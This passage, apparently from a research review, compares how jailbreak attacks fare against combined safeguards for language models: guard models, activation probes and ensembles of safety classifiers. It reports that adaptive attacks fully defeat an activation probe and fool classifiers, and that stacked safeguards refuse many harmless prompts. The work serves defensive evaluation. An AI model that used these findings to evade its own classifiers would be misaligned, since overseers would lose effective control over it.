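The third quantity they measure is the attack's success rate against the assembled system. Without the guard model, the attack got past the six remaining safeguards on 57% of requests. The predicted rate, which is the share of requests on which all six had failed separately, was only 47%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but the attack's randomness could explain much of it. Against the undefended model, the attack succeeds on 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs both succeed on only 67%, so this method would predict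 a seven-point improvement from two useless safeguards. For the two text filters, which blocked almost nothing, the predicted rate was 65% and the measured rate 72%.

The false refusals are better evidence that the safeguards interact, because they involve no random search. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

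Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences and reached a more favourable conclusion. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations were much safer and barely reduced the quality of ordinary answers. Their attackers couldn't see inside the system and had a fixed number of queries. They also measured quality on ordinary instructions, which are less likely to cause false refusals than prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two studies are therefore compatible, and their different conclusions show how much the results depend on the attacker and the harmless prompts.

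A safeguard's strength can also change with the type of attack. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the first search but 19% from a language model that rewrote its own prompts, even though the second attack tried only a thirtieth as many candidates. The probe at the middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adapted ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker could check each candidate against the probe. Anthropic's claim that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output may be true for attackers who, like its red-teamers, see only the system's responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only single prompts and two small, older models, so their figures may not apply to current commercial systems.

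### Whether mixing architectures helps

Classifiers with different architectures might have different weaknesses, so a large gap between their scores can alert an operator that one has been fooled. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the safety classifiers DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Leong altered prompts with a gradient-based attack to fool DeBERTa, then measured how far apart the classifiers' scores were on the 49 prompts that DeBERTa rated safe after the attack.

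Pairs with different architectures showed no clear advantage (F = 3.30, p = 0.070), and the type of pair explained only 1.1% of the variation in the gaps. The largest average gap, 0.899, was between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which belong to the same family.

Leong warns that this does not show that architecture is irrelevant. The reported statistics are consistent with a test on 294 gaps, one for each of 49 prompts and six pairs, but the pairs reuse the same four classifiers and prompts. With so few classifiers, one unusual one could hide a real effect or create a false one.

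The best single classifier caught 46 of the 49 attacks by disagreeing with DeBERTa. Two classifiers together caught 48, and adding a third caught no more. Each alarm threshold allowed about 5% false alarms. If the false alarms are independent and any classifier can raise the alarm, the false alarm rate is about 10% with two classifiers and 14% with three.

These results are for an attacker who targets only DeBERTa. In a separate test, an attacker with access to two versions of a larger DeBERTa model fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that the models had originally rated unsafe. Leong didn't run the same joint attack on classifiers with different architectures, where mixing might help most.

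### Lessons from image ensembles that remain untested

Constitutional Classifiers++ averages logits, which in ensembles of image classifiers lets one badly fooled member outweigh the others. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a comparison with averaging probabilities or voting. The risk could be serious, since the adaptive attack on Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe lowered its score by 66 points on average. In an equally weighted average of logits, a fall that large could cancel out even a very confident score from another classifier. If the system averaged probabilities, a probe at 0 and a classifier at 0.99 would still give 0.495, which is above a low enough threshold.

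It is also unclear whether an ensemble beats a single classifier with the same total compute. The probe takes so little compute that it is probably worth adding to any external classifier, but the case for adding a second external classifier is weaker. These studies do not train the members on attacks against the whole ensemble, although that worked better than training for diversity in small image networks.

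Certificates are the hardest part to carry over to classifiers that guard language models, because they require a distance from the input within which the prediction can't change. Voting over altered copies of a prompt resembles randomized smoothing, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, voting lowered the attack's success rate only from 74% to 65%.
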